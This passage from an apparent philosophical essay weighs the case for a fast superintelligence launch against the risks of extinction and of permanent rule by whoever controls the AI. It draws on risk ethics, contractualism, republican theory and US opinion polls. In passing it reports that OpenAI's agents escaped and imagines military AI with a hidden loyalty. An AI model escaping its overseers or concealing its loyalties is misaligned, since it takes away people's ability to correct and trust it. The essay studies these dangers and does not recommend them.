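Wide access to the treatments depends partly on how power is distributed, because a government that answers to voters is one of the main reasons to expect such access. The probability of a successful rescue is the probability that the technology works multiplied by the probability that the treatments then reach the people in peril. A coup could sharply lower the second probability even if the science succeeded. This gives cautious defenders of speed their own reason to want strong institutions before the launch.

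### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette stays safe. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will live for perhaps several months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health.

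Bostrom is right that not building superintelligence is also dangerous, but how well his surgery analogy fits depends on the person. At the death rates he gives, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have less than a 1 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait. If launching superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a healthy 20-year-old who could benefit just as much ten years later would be taking a large and mostly avoidable risk. An 85-year-old with a failing heart is in the position of Bostrom's patient, but a launch would expose both people to the risk at the same time.

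A failed operation also kills one patient, while a failed launch could kill everybody. Bostrom's simplest model favours accepting a 97 percent risk of extinction for a chance at very long lives. One reader of his post imagined a launch that would instead kill 97 percent of humanity for certain and give the survivors those long lives. The expected years of life are the same, but almost everyone would find the offer horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was never meant to show what is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the outcomes match. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to show that a risk is proportionate.

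In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. A defender of speed could say that people are confused and would choose the operation if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when the stakes are so high. His guess is not based on a survey, and a terminally ill person might well answer differently.

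Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, arguing that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense, and that a count of healthy years leaves all of this out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not done. On the question of who decides, he noted that a surgical patient has the final say but an outside analysis can still inform the choice.

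### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation until a more skilful surgeon is available. Someone with 40 years left would be wise to wait a few years if surgeons were improving quickly. If the patient is humanity as a whole, however, some people will die before the operation, whatever its date.

Bostrom warns that when the appointed day comes, the patient may postpone the surgery, then do the same next time. A society could do this even if nobody in it were indecisive. If its leaders are always healthy and have decades ahead of them, each new group has its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant government or an international body could keep delaying for a long time. A deadline would help, as would a test that the institutions can actually pass.

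Conditions may also get worse during a delay. AI systems just short of AGI could spread bioweapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air or help to start a major war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

In the surgery analogy, better alignment research corresponds to a more skilled surgeon. Skill reduces the risk of a mistake during the operation, but it doesn't protect a patient whom the surgeon intends to exploit. That patient needs a better hospital, where managers can dismiss the surgeon and colleagues can inspect the records.

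### When the surgeon keeps control

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient either recovers or dies. Suppose instead that the patient wakes up healthy, with centuries ahead, but the surgeon now decides where they live, what they read and whether they may see another doctor. The patient can't appeal to anyone, and their children will live under the surgeon's control too.

The LessWrong user cousin_it replied to Bostrom's post that the paper compares ordinary life, long life and extinction, but leaves out the possibility that the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Other readers were less pessimistic. One argued that masters have no economic use for servants once machines do everything better, and that people who are merely selfish may still share what they would hardly miss. Another thought that a luxurious world whose inhabitants had been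 brainwashed into thanking their emperor for eternal life would arguably be far better than the present world of suffering and death.

Many dying people might accept a comfortable life under an unaccountable ruler if the only alternative were death next month, and that choice would be reasonable. Measured in years of life, this outcome is a successful rescue.

It still fails the condition that a rescue must end. Suppose Feinberg's hiker survives the blizzard and then stays, locks the owner out and takes over the valley, including its court. The storm justified only the three days in the cabin. The owner also cannot collect compensation, because the hiker now appoints the judges. In Thomson's terms, a justified infringement has become a violation, even if the hiker feeds everyone in the valley well.

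A defender of speed can correctly reply that responsible developers do not intend to rule anyone, and that permanent rule is only a risk. That risk has to be weighed against the lives that would be lost during a delay. Lasting rule would also fall on people who were never in peril, including future generations, and nobody could correct it. But permanence alone doesn't settle whether the risk is proportionate, because death is permanent too, while a ruler might relent or lose power after all.

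This risk also differs from the risk of death on the operating table because it is not inherent in the treatment. Heart surgery carries some risk of death because the surgeon has to cut into the heart, but it does not require giving anyone authority over the patient's later life. Similarly, an AI system powerful enough to cure ageing may carry some unavoidable danger of escaping control, but curing ageing does not require one person to command an army of machines or a company to hide its best models. If a developer could deliver the same medicines more safely, under outside audits and with limits on who commands military AI, the rescue argument could not excuse leaving those precautions out.

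The argument can still include the deaths that occur because precautions take time. At 170,000 deaths a day, an audit that delayed a launch by a month could result in up to about five million deaths, if the treatments would have saved everyone and arrived a month later as a result. A death toll that large is a strong reason to train the auditors and establish the legal powers before the system is finished, so that the launch does not have to wait for them.

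## Who may impose a risk on everyone else

Unlike a heart patient, who risks only their own life, whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Theories about when people may impose a risk on others give different answers to a simple case. An island has 1,000 inhabitants, each with 40 years left to live. A company there owns a machine that makes a medicine adding 20 years to the life of anyone who takes it. But starting the machine would also give the company's owner lifelong control over ten islanders, chosen by lottery, who would have no vote, no court to appeal to and no way to leave. Every islander thinks such a life no better than death. Starting the machine would therefore give each islander a 99 percent chance of gaining 20 years and a 1 percent chance of losing 40, an expected gain of 19.4 years, but ten people would be certain to lose.

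### Whether there is a right against risk

People have a right not to be enslaved, but it is harder to say whether they also have a right not to face a 1 percent risk of slavery. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights already counts as a violation, and found no good answer. One approach is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid anything above a set limit. But natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they can't dismiss a harm because it is small. Yet without a limit, nobody could drive a car, since driving always puts others at some risk. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examines two possible solutions: setting a threshold, or letting people infringe the right if they pay compensation.

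In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) doubts that people have a right against risk as such. A landowner who throws a log onto a public road slightly endangers a neighbour who walks there every morning. It would be odd to say that he also infringes a right of everyone who might have tripped over it, including someone who was in Hong Kong that day. Yet playing Russian roulette on a person who never finds out is clearly wrong. Thomson argues that this is wrong because the shooter imposed a high risk without a good reason.

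Sometimes there is a good reason to impose a risk even when somebody is sure to die. In one of Thomson's cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five track workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. The trolley company assigned the six workers to their places by lot that morning. Before the draw, each worker had a better chance of surviving if the bystander would turn the trolley. Thomson concludes that because turning it was then to everyone's advantage, the bystander may do so, though he doesn't have to. By the same reasoning, the island company may start its machine.

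That conclusion depends on the lottery. Thomson also imagines the Beam Fitters, workers who always work alone. Turning the trolley lowers their chances of survival, so they have good reason to object. If the ten losers on the island were the families living next to the machine, they would have the same objection.

AI development is closer to the Beam Fitters' case, because people already know a good deal about their own position. Healthy 20-year-olds know they have time to wait for better medicine, and dying patients know they don't. The executives of a leading AI company know they are unlikely to be among the people who lose their say.

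### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, assumes that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and asks what can override it. He thinks a greater total benefit is not enough. In his example, engineers can stop a gas leak either by sending in a repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or by releasing the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths in total. Sending in the repairman minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to treat the repairman so unfairly.

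Hansson would allow a risk only if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that is equitable and works to the advantage of the person exposed. Requiring every individual risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. People instead exchange risks. They let others drive near them in return for permission to drive near others, and they put up with fumes from one factory while using the products of another that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood. Hansson requires equity as well as advantage because a society could give one class safe and comfortable lives while another did dangerous work and was barely better off than with no society at all.

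The island machine works to everyone's advantage, but it probably isn't equitable. Drivers endanger each other, but the islanders impose no risk on the owner comparable to their own risk of becoming the owner's servants. The company could improve the bargain by giving the medicine away and sharing its profits, but the risk would still be one-sided, as it is with an AI developer whose executives might end up in charge.

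Hansson also explains why a favourable average can mislead. If a seat-belt law lowers expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. Luck doesn't even out over a single event, such as a nuclear war or the launch of superintelligence.

### Judging a risk before or after the fact

Under contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints, however many, never outweigh a serious one. A contractualist would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

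Contractualists disagree about when to measure people's complaints. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument and then argues against it. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg in each child. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. If complaints are measured afterwards, the children who die have the strongest complaint, and the doctors should have used the vaccine that paralyses.

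Frick recommends the riskier vaccine. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the expected value for one child, Ann, is 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine for her, and the same is true of every other child. The doctors could tell each family afterwards that they had done what was best for that child.

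On Frick's view, the company may start the island machine because doing so improves everyone's prospects. If we instead judge by the actual losses afterwards, the company should leave it off, because each servant loses 40 years with the machine on, while no islander would lose more than 20 with it off. If the company knows in advance who the ten losers will be, it may not start the machine under either approach.

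Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and the hostage inside would die. The other 25 have thicker glass, so those hostages would survive but be disfigured, which would lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that the bystander should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference, and it is hard to disagree with him.

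This matters for AI because the losers from a coup would not be chosen by lottery. They would mostly be people who are already far from power, even if nobody can yet list them. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints only for objective chance, never for our ignorance of who will lose. His view could still permit a truly random draw on the island, but it would not let a developer discount complaints because it had never worked out whom its product would endanger.

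Contractualism can also favour speed. Suppose the islanders differ in age, and starting the machine now carries a 10 percent risk that the owner will enslave everyone. Five years of work on safeguards would cut this to 2 percent. An 85-year-old with one year left would die during the delay, but can expect about 18 years if the machine starts now. A 20-year-old with 60 years left loses only about six expected years by not waiting. If the strongest single complaint decides, the machine should start now, however many 20-year-olds there are. A contractualist who rejects this conclusion has to explain why a complaint about waiting should count for less than a complaint about danger.

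### Doing and allowing harm

The usual explanation is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Most people agree with Thomson that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five who need organs, even though the five will then die. By this reasoning, a developer whose launch brings about a tyranny harms its victims, while one that waits fails to relieve patients of diseases they already had.

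The distinction fits a company that voluntarily stops work, because the company only withholds help. It fits a government ban less well, because a ban stops other people from helping. The best defense of a ban is that people may stop a rescue that puts others at serious risk.

The launch may not be a clear case of doing harm either. In many of the coups Forethought describes, a president or general seizes power using systems someone else built. The developer then enables the harm rather than doing it, which most people consider less bad, but a company that knew how easily its product could be used in a coup would share the blame.

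Dying patients have not consented to a delay either. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would compare the expected losses. People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it rarely think this difference justifies allowing any number of deaths. But it is a good reason to ask for a stronger justification from those who would launch than from those who would wait. That reason weakens the longer the wait lasts and the less anyone achieves during it.

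Nozick's discussion of dangerous drivers suggests what a government might owe to patients if it delays AI that could help them. Banning people with epilepsy from driving makes others safer, but it seriously disadvantages people who might never have hurt anyone. Nozick considers whether those who gain safety should compensate the people they restrict, who will need taxis or a chauffeur. He doesn't think people owe compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. An AI company that has to wait may resemble the roulette player, but the patients endangered nobody. A government that delays advanced AI for the safety of others arguably owes patients something, such as heavy spending on narrower medical research and earlier access to experimental treatments.

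### Actual and hypothetical consent

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties if everyone agreed to the launch. Hansson points out that requiring actual consent gives each person a veto over every car and coal fire, so people end up blocking one another. With AI, healthy people could veto a launch and dying patients could veto a ban.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and thinking clearly. Hansson doubts that it gives a definite answer, because some sensible people judge a risk by its average result and others by its worst.

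Thomson thinks that hypothetical consent has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. In her example, a tree has fallen on David, who is unconscious and will die unless a doctor cuts off his leg. The doctor may operate because the operation is good for David, even if he would refuse it out of confusion and pain. If David would let someone cut his throat because he believed that he had killed Cock Robin, his willingness would not make the killing permissible. But his deep convictions do count, so if he is a committed Christian Scientist, the doctor must not operate.

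On Thomson's account, a fast launch has to be to each person's real advantage, given what they care about most. It isn't enough to claim that any reasonable person would agree to it. Some people care more about governing themselves or keeping a religious way of life than about living longer, and while they could refuse a longevity drug, they could not refuse a new ruler.

Legislation is a workable substitute for consent. A law binds people who opposed it, but they can argue against it beforehand and campaign for its repeal afterwards. Opinion polls can inform legislators but don't authorise anything. But even a large majority has a weaker claim to accept a risk of permanent rule, because people who later regretted the decision could not reverse it.

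### Whether money could make up for lost power

Where consent is impractical, compensation might replace it. Nozick considers three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it provided the person pays anyone actually harmed, or allow it provided the person pays everyone exposed to the risk.

Paying the ten servants on the island would achieve little, since the owner controls them and could take the money back. Nozick observes that if nobody can compensate for a certain injury, allowing it only with compensation amounts to banning it. Paying all 1,000 islanders in advance with company shares seems better, and many would gladly accept. But the shares would be worth something only while a court would enforce the owner's promises, and the losers would have no such court.

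Fear is a further harm. Nozick imagines someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. He would spend the month nervous and jumping at noises. If the stranger breaks somebody else's arm instead, the first man gets nothing for his month of worry. Nozick takes this as a reason to ban frightening acts outright, though he accepts that a small enough risk may frighten nobody. The argument therefore applies to AI only to the extent that people fear losing control of their lives.

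Votes protect what people own, because voters can together remove a government that breaks its promises, including a promise to keep paying them. Someone might still think a generous payment is a good price for their vote, since one vote among millions hardly ever decides an election. If everyone sold their vote, nobody could remove the ruler. The ruler might still pay for centuries, and people might live very well, but they would have no way to make the payments continue.

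*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a related objection to Frick, that his approach cannot explain why anyone owes compensation to the eventual victims of a risky practice. If good prospects beforehand were the whole justification, the ten servants would have no complaint after the lottery.

### Who judges the emergency

Nozick remarks that a rule allowing risky acts when their benefits are "great enough" is little help unless society has some way of deciding when they are. So far the companies building advanced AI have mostly decided this for themselves, and they stand to gain wealth and authority by going ahead. On the island, the machine stops being a good bet for the inhabitants if more than a third of them would become servants, but it remains a good bet for the owner however many do. Even an honest owner might therefore be slow to notice that the estimate of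 ten was too low.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a judgment is wrong. Surgeons earn money from operations they recommend, and patients deal with this by asking for a second opinion. People who favour delay have interests too, since a company that has fallen behind gains from a halt and officials gain authority from a long emergency. Developers should supply the evidence, because their engineers usually know their systems better than outsiders do, but somebody who gains from neither speed nor delay should make the decision. That person needs to see the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how much a company can still hold back from the public.

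### The objection to a kind ruler

So far the islanders have feared that the owner will treat some of them badly. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, objects to unchecked power even when nobody comes to harm. Pettit, who belongs to a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, holds that a person is dominated in a choice if someone else can interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions may let them speak freely at election time, but they still speak with the employer's permission.

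In a variant of the island case, the machine creates no servants but gives its owner the power to enslave anyone. The owner is kind and never uses this power. All 1,000 islanders get their 20 years, and a calculation of expected benefits shows no loss. On Pettit's view, every one of them has lost their freedom. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The islanders fail this test with the owner even if they feel no fear. People can also be dominated without knowing it, as they would be in a country whose army ran on AI with a hidden loyalty.

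Pettit allows that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough, and he does not ask for total protection. His argument shows that a takeover would do harm even if people lived long, comfortable lives, but it does not show that domination is worse than death.

One reply is that people are far from free already. Disease closes off more choices than most rulers do, although it cannot dominate anyone in Pettit's sense because it has no will. Poverty is a better example for defenders of fast development, since poor people often depend on the goodwill of employers and landlords. AI that made everyone rich could free people from that dependence, though it might subject them to a much stronger power.

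Existing governments also have great power over their citizens. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that no society can meet Pettit's standard. A government dominates its people unless they are strong enough to resist it, and a people that strong can dominate any individual. If Simpson is right, some domination is unavoidable, and the fact that AI would bring some is no objection to it.

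The amount of power still matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman tradition distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties. Today a citizen can sometimes use one against the other, by taking an employer to court or relying on a newspaper that the government doesn't own. A group with sole control of superintelligence could hold both kinds of power, and people would then have no separate power to appeal to. Someone who already lives under a dictator has less to lose, but would still lose the hope of outliving the regime.

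### Launching without other countries' agreement

A launch in one country would also expose people in every other country to its risks, though they have no vote there. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, compares this to seizing a short-sighted man in an alley, drugging him and correcting his eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation succeeds, the attacker has taken away his choice. The essay argues that launching even an AI that works exactly as its developers intend would be an act of aggression, because it could impose their values on people who reject them. It imagines a developer who must explain the launch to all eight billion people in turn, each with a gun and permission to shoot, and predicts that the developer would be dead before reaching the hundredth. Governments that felt equally threatened, some of them nuclear-armed, might attack first.

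Smith (2024), in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that people may use force, even extreme force, to stop someone from imposing a grave risk on them, although it is hard to say which of their rights the risk infringes. If a launch posed a comparable risk to lives in other countries or to their independence, those countries might be entitled to prevent it.

The first reader to reply to the LessWrong essay objected that its argument would also rule out industrialisation, which transformed the world without anyone's consent. The same reader expected companies to sell AI that does what each customer wants, so that no single set of values would dominate. That is a good answer if AI develops gradually and several suppliers keep pace with each other, but a poor one if one company or country gets years ahead in a few months.

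The essay also applies the word "aggression" too broadly. In international law it normally means the use of armed force, and a new technology that offends people's values is not an attack on them. The charge is most convincing when a launch would let one government coerce the others. It would be much weaker against a country that shared its medicines and accepted outside limits on military AI. Requiring every government to agree would create a different injustice, because a dictator could veto treatments for sick people everywhere.

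Bombing a data centre to prevent an AI launch could start a war that would endanger billions of people who have not consented to that risk either. A government that wants to justify such an attack must therefore meet the same demands it makes of the developer, including trying safer means first. It would at least have to offer its rival inspections and a mutual halt before claiming that force was the only option left.

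## What the public and AI researchers say about the pace

Opinion polls can show whether the public wants the bargain on offer. In the United States, most people think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Date and sample | Choices offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26, 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
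| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2,051 adults | US companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27, 1,202 adults | US companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, or not fast enough | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
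| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5, 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

In every poll, 8 percent or less of respondents want AI development to go faster. The share who want a slowdown is less certain. CBS and Quinnipiac ran polls about a week apart that both let people choose between stopping and slowing, but the combined totals for those two options were 55 and 77 percent, respectively. Quinnipiac included a reason and an end point in both options ("until their safety can be evaluated"), while CBS included neither. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but probably not all 22 points.

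The other three pollsters asked people what they thought of AI's speed but didn't ask which policy they wanted. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep going because Chinese companies will.

### Only after proof of safety

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed. Another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

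People often add these figures together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as 64 percent of Americans opposing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But nearly half of that group rejected superintelligence outright, so passing a safety test would not satisfy them. The institute released the survey alongside its call for a prohibition, which is a reason for caution, though the paper reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the 64 percent figure.

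People were uneasy about AI's speed before this year's incidents. Fox's poll came six months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. In 2023, when the best models were far weaker, about 60 percent of respondents supported the institute's proposed six-month pause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite these 2023 figures as part of their evidence that people see AI as increasingly dangerous. They show that many people were worried, but not that the worry has grown. CBS's 55 percent in 2026 is lower than the support for a pause in 2023, but the questions differ too much for a fair comparison.

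### Trust in companies and governments

Americans seem to want rules for AI without fully trusting the government to write them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation, and that people preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation.

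In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. Such a switch could help against a system that escapes control, but it would do little against a president or chief executive who held it.

In the Maryland survey, majorities of both parties supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This is the result most relevant to coups, because such a treaty could deny a would-be ruler some of the machines that might replace soldiers. However, people may have supported it for other reasons, such as fear of war or accidents. None of these results shows whether people would accept a superintelligence that was perfectly safe in the technical sense but controlled by one company or one government.

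### AI researchers

Recent evidence on researchers' views is much more limited. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI professionals, about two-thirds of them academics, when AGI should be built. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and some wanted rapid development. The survey found little consensus within or between the groups. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, so their result comes from about ten people at most.

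In a much larger survey from 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 participating AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Researchers who feared a dictator more than a rogue AI might have given low numbers, since the human species is arguably not disempowered when a few humans rule the rest. The estimates also don't show what pace the researchers wanted. Bostrom's calculations favour a launch at risks well above 5 percent, while many people would call for a halt at 1 percent.

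Samples of volunteers can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. Similarly, 1,386 AI company employees have now signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that number doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

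### The reasoning behind the answers

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people arrive at views like these. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI. They found the interviewees through LinkedIn events. All spoke English and half lived in the United States, so they don't represent the public or even the AI industry, but the interviewees had thought about AI for longer than most poll respondents.

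People who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, and seldom weighed them against each other. Many who favoured unrestricted development put moral questions aside. One said the ethics were already settled, and another stopped listening on hearing words like "catastrophic".

The interviewers also asked directly about trade-offs, and some people denied that there were any. One argued that companies would have to behave ethically to make money because nobody would use untrustworthy AI. Those who did see trade-offs consistently thought someone else should decide them. Even an interviewee with a senior job in AI policy described the role as laying out options for other people to choose from. If professionals find this so hard, people giving a pollster a quick answer are unlikely to have carefully weighed possible cures against the risk of catastrophe.

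Several interviewees worried about concentrated power. Deepak, a data scientist, recalled how Britain bought Indian cotton cheaply, processed it at home and sold the products back, which ruined India's textile industry. He feared that a few companies or countries could now use AI to manipulate people as well as economies. Another interviewee, Raymond, thought AI must be able to refuse orders, because obedient tools would let a malicious person do enormous damage.

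Anthis and colleagues warn that public arguments for a slowdown can backfire. People may reduce "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing down, was critical in the decision to start the company.

### The trade-off and the people it divides

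No major poll seems to have asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept for earlier medical cures. The Future of Life Institute came closer than most when it asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and a majority called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason". But that answer doesn't show how many years of medical progress they would give up. Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk therefore remains untested.

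A better question would state both the risk of moving fast and the harm of waiting. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept a ten-year wait if it cut the chance of permanent dictatorship from 10 percent to 2 percent but also delayed a cure for most cancers by ten years. They could then vary the numbers and see where people change their minds.

They would also need to check whether old, sick and poor people favour speed more than others do, as Bostrom's argument implies. Hendrix breaks the polls down only by party, which can't test this. The interviews are weak evidence for the opposite. Younger professionals found the fast pace more exciting and less worrying, while senior ones feared that their skills were becoming obsolete. But the interviewees were thinking about their careers, and might have answered differently about their remaining years of life.

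Party differences may partly reflect what politicians have told their supporters. In October 2025 a survey of 2,519 US adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue. In Fox's January 2026 poll, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too quickly. By that autumn, when Democrats were attacking the Trump administration for resisting regulation, the gap was 22 to 27 points in the three polls that reported results by party. The questions differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

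All of these polls are American, although most of the people a launch would affect live elsewhere. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, describes a 2025 project in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude in 159 countries. It asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but not how fast it should develop, and people who already use Claude are likely to be keener on AI than other people. Landemore suggests that people in Africa and India may put more weight on economic development and control of their own data, and Westerners more on precaution. That would fit Bostrom's view that poor countries gain from speed, but they could also lose the most independence, given Deepak's worry about a new colonialism.

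### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Even with better questions, a majority in a poll would not mean that each person exposed to the risk had consented, and most respondents would still have spent little time on the subject. Elon University's *Poll* surveyed 1,005 US adults in July 2025 about AI's effects on human abilities and found the public more likely than experts to say they didn't know. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polling gives only "broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals.

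Citizens' assemblies give members, chosen by lottery, time to hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called it. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only when they stop trusting the others. In the same way, companies and governments that would prefer a shared slowdown may race because they expect their rivals to. They need a way to check on each other and a witness whom all of them believe.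 Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government, so the assembly is meant to be a more credible witness.

A trusted witness would help only if governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that would rather win alone faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would not change its choice.

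Ordinary citizens also can't inspect an AI model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of work, in which assemblies judge what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but don't diagnose urgent technical incidents. Technical evaluators could estimate the dangers, and the assembly could then decide how long a delay it would accept for a given reduction in risk, which pollsters haven't asked.

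In an August essay, Landemore writes that the best process would hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but that there may not be enough years left for it. She therefore proposes three stages. First, AI chatbots would consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. Participants would then debate it online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

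The fast first stage would depend on the companies whose power is in dispute, because only their chatbots reach so many people. Their models would also summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the apparent values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries compared. She would use several models and have people check and correct the results.

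She accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. This is a good defence of an imperfect start in ordinary politics, but a weaker one for a launch that might lead to lock-in.

Another problem is that deliberative panels have usually had only tens or hundreds of members. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI tools to let tens of thousands of people take part while still talking in small groups. Meta has already held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, but they were about harassment in virtual reality, a much narrower subject.

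Even a well-run assembly might change nothing. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* observes that few of the many experiments in citizen deliberation on AI have had a realistic plan for influencing the powerful. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised them, says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. She compares the force of her proposed global agreement to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which took decades to gain its influence. A national assembly could have an effect sooner if its legislature promised in advance to vote on the recommendations, but people in other countries would again have no say.

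## Calculations of how long to wait

To decide how long a delay it would accept, an assembly or legislature needs to know what each year of waiting gains and loses. Bostrom calculates this in detail in a 2026 paper. He takes the person-affecting view throughout and counts only human extinction as a disaster. His formulas are simple enough to adapt to other dangers, including rule by a small group.

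### Launching now or never

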